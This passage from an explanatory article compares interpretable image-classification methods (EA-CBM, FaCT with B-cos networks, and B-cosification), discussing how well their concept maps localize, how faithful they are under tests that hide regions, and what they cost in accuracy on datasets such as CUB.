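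A model can also place a concept's map well but recognise the concept poorly. On CUB, EA-CBM had the highest average precision for concepts of all the models, but it was only 32.1%. The penalties did not improve it. In single runs, it was 32.0% with them and 32.8% without them. A map could mark the forehead in every photograph without distinguishing a blue forehead from a grey one. The test would not detect this because it includes only photographs in which the concept is present.

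### Maps improve without the scores

Training on regions might improve a model's maps without changing the evidence its concept scores depend on. Yan and colleagues' experiments provide unusually clear evidence on this. They trained versions of EA-CBM with different combinations of the penalties, then hid each concept's region and compared the drop in its score with the average drop from hiding control regions on the same object. They filled the hidden regions differently than in training.

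The table shows how often the map passed the location test and how often hiding the concept's own region caused the larger drop. The second figure would be about 50% by chance. PACO-LVIS is a collection of images of everyday objects with their parts outlined.

| Penalties used | CUB: map passes | CUB: own region causes larger drop | PACO-LVIS: map passes | PACO-LVIS: own region causes larger drop |
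|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 66.3% | 39.9% | 57.1% |
| Matching and grounding | 98.2% | 66.6% | 82.9% | 61.3% |
| Perturbation only | 23.5% | 95.2% | 44.4% | 77.2% |
| All three | 98.4% | 96.1% | 83.6% | 78.2% |

On CUB, matching and grounding raised the map score by 80 points but barely changed how the concept score responded when regions were hidden. Training with the perturbation penalty alone made the scores depend much more on the right region but left most of the maps wrong. A transformer's concept score can therefore depend on something other than the region marked by a map made from its patch tokens. This is consistent with transformers' ability to move evidence from one patch to another.

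The separation was less sharp on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, where matching and grounding alone raised the second figure from 76.1% to 90.8%.

The second figure counts tiny and large differences equally, but the sizes of the drops show the same pattern. On CUB, the average difference between the two drops, divided by the average size of the control drop, was 1.43 with no penalties, 1.27 with matching and grounding, and 4.87 when the perturbation penalty was added to those two. Most of EA-CBM's better reasoning thus comes from the perturbation penalty, which trains the response directly.

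A harder test would use the bird's head as the control region. Yan and colleagues tested against controls made by moving a copy of the region's outline elsewhere on the object, and the CUB audit found that random regions often miss the head. A "wing" score could respond more to the wing than to the belly and still depend mostly on the head. Some of the controls used in training were other marked parts, which should discourage dependence on the head, but the reported figures don't rule it out.

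### The price in accuracy

Whether building concepts into a model lowers its accuracy depends on which classifier we compare it with. The table compares concept models with classifiers that have no concept bottleneck. For EA-CBM, that classifier is a linear one trained on CLIP's features for the whole image.

| Concept model | Images | Without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality-aware CBM | CUB | 78.3% | 75.2% |
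| Locality-aware CBM | Cars | 83.5% | 79.3% |
| Locality-aware CBM | Skin disease | 52.7% | 50.2% |
| EA-CBM, transformer | CUB | 84.4% | 86.0% |
| EA-CBM, frozen transformer | CUB | 84.4% | 75.5% |
| EA-CBM, convolutional network | CUB | 67.1% | 54.3% |

EA-CBM's higher accuracy in the fourth row may not come from the concepts, because EA-CBM also retrains the last block of the transformer, while the linear classifier uses CLIP unchanged. When the researchers froze the whole transformer, EA-CBM scored 9 points below the linear classifier on CUB, but slightly above it on four of the other five datasets with marked regions. The region penalties made little difference to accuracy on CUB, where EA-CBM identified 85.9% of species with them and 86.2% without them, each in a single run.

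High accuracy can also be a sign that concept scores contain information about the species that their names don't describe. EA-CBM identifies 86% of species, far more than the 37.5% that the CUB audit reached from the annotators' labels alone. This gap makes such leakage likely, though it doesn't measure it. Training on regions does not remove the problem, because a score that depends only on the wing could still contain other details of the wing.

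FaCT's loss of under 3% also doesn't include any accuracy lost by using a B-cos network instead of an ordinary one. Böhle and colleagues report that B-cos networks are about as accurate as ordinary ones, and that their best models exceed 80% on ImageNet. B-cos networks may take more computing time, however. *B-cos Networks* (2022), which introduced the method, reported that training and running them took up to 60% longer, but predicted that better software would reduce the difference. FaCT's SAE adds less than 0.2 milliseconds per image.

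### Human labels as a target

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues reject human part labels as a standard, while Yan and colleagues train their model to match them.

When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained FaCT on the bird dataset CUB, an early layer contained many background concepts, such as branches, water and land. But EA-CBM's concept list for CUB describes only the birds. If water helps to identify a gull, a model restricted to that list has to either ignore the water or encode it in another concept's score. The perturbation penalty discourages the second option but doesn't rule it out.

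FaCT can include water as a concept, but a concept's contribution and map would be exact even if people misnamed it. Checking the names people give its concepts therefore still requires labels.

The methods could also be combined. EA-CBM's exact sum stops at the patch tokens, but a transformer made of B-cos layers could trace the evidence in those tokens back to the pixels. Neither team tests such a model.

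### Explaining a different network

An explanation from one of these models describes that model's decisions, not those of a network already in use. This matters little to someone willing to switch to the new model. But if a hospital wants to know why its current system misread a scan, an explanation from a replacement is weak evidence, even if the two systems are equally accurate.

*B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial answer by converting existing networks into B-cos networks. The method first rewrites a network as a B-cos network with B = 1 and its original biases. This version computes the same outputs, but its explanations are hard to interpret. The method then raises B to 2, removes the biases and trains the network further to recover its accuracy. This matched the accuracy of training from scratch 4.7 times as fast for one convolutional network and 9 times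 as fast for a vision transformer.

The conversion makes these models much easier to produce, but it does not fully answer the objection, because the explanations become readable only after changes that turn the original network into a different one. Arya and colleagues show that the converted networks are accurate and interpretable, but not that they make each decision for the same reasons as the originals.

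The frozen version of EA-CBM comes closer to explaining an existing network, because Yan and colleagues left CLIP's transformer unchanged and trained only the concept vectors and the final classifier. Its map scores stayed within 3.9 points of the full model's on all six datasets, so the transformer's activations already contained enough local information for concept vectors trained on marked regions to find roughly the right regions. Yan and colleagues did not report the hidden-region test for this version, so the results support the claim that concept vectors can locate concepts more than the claim that they faithfully explain decisions.
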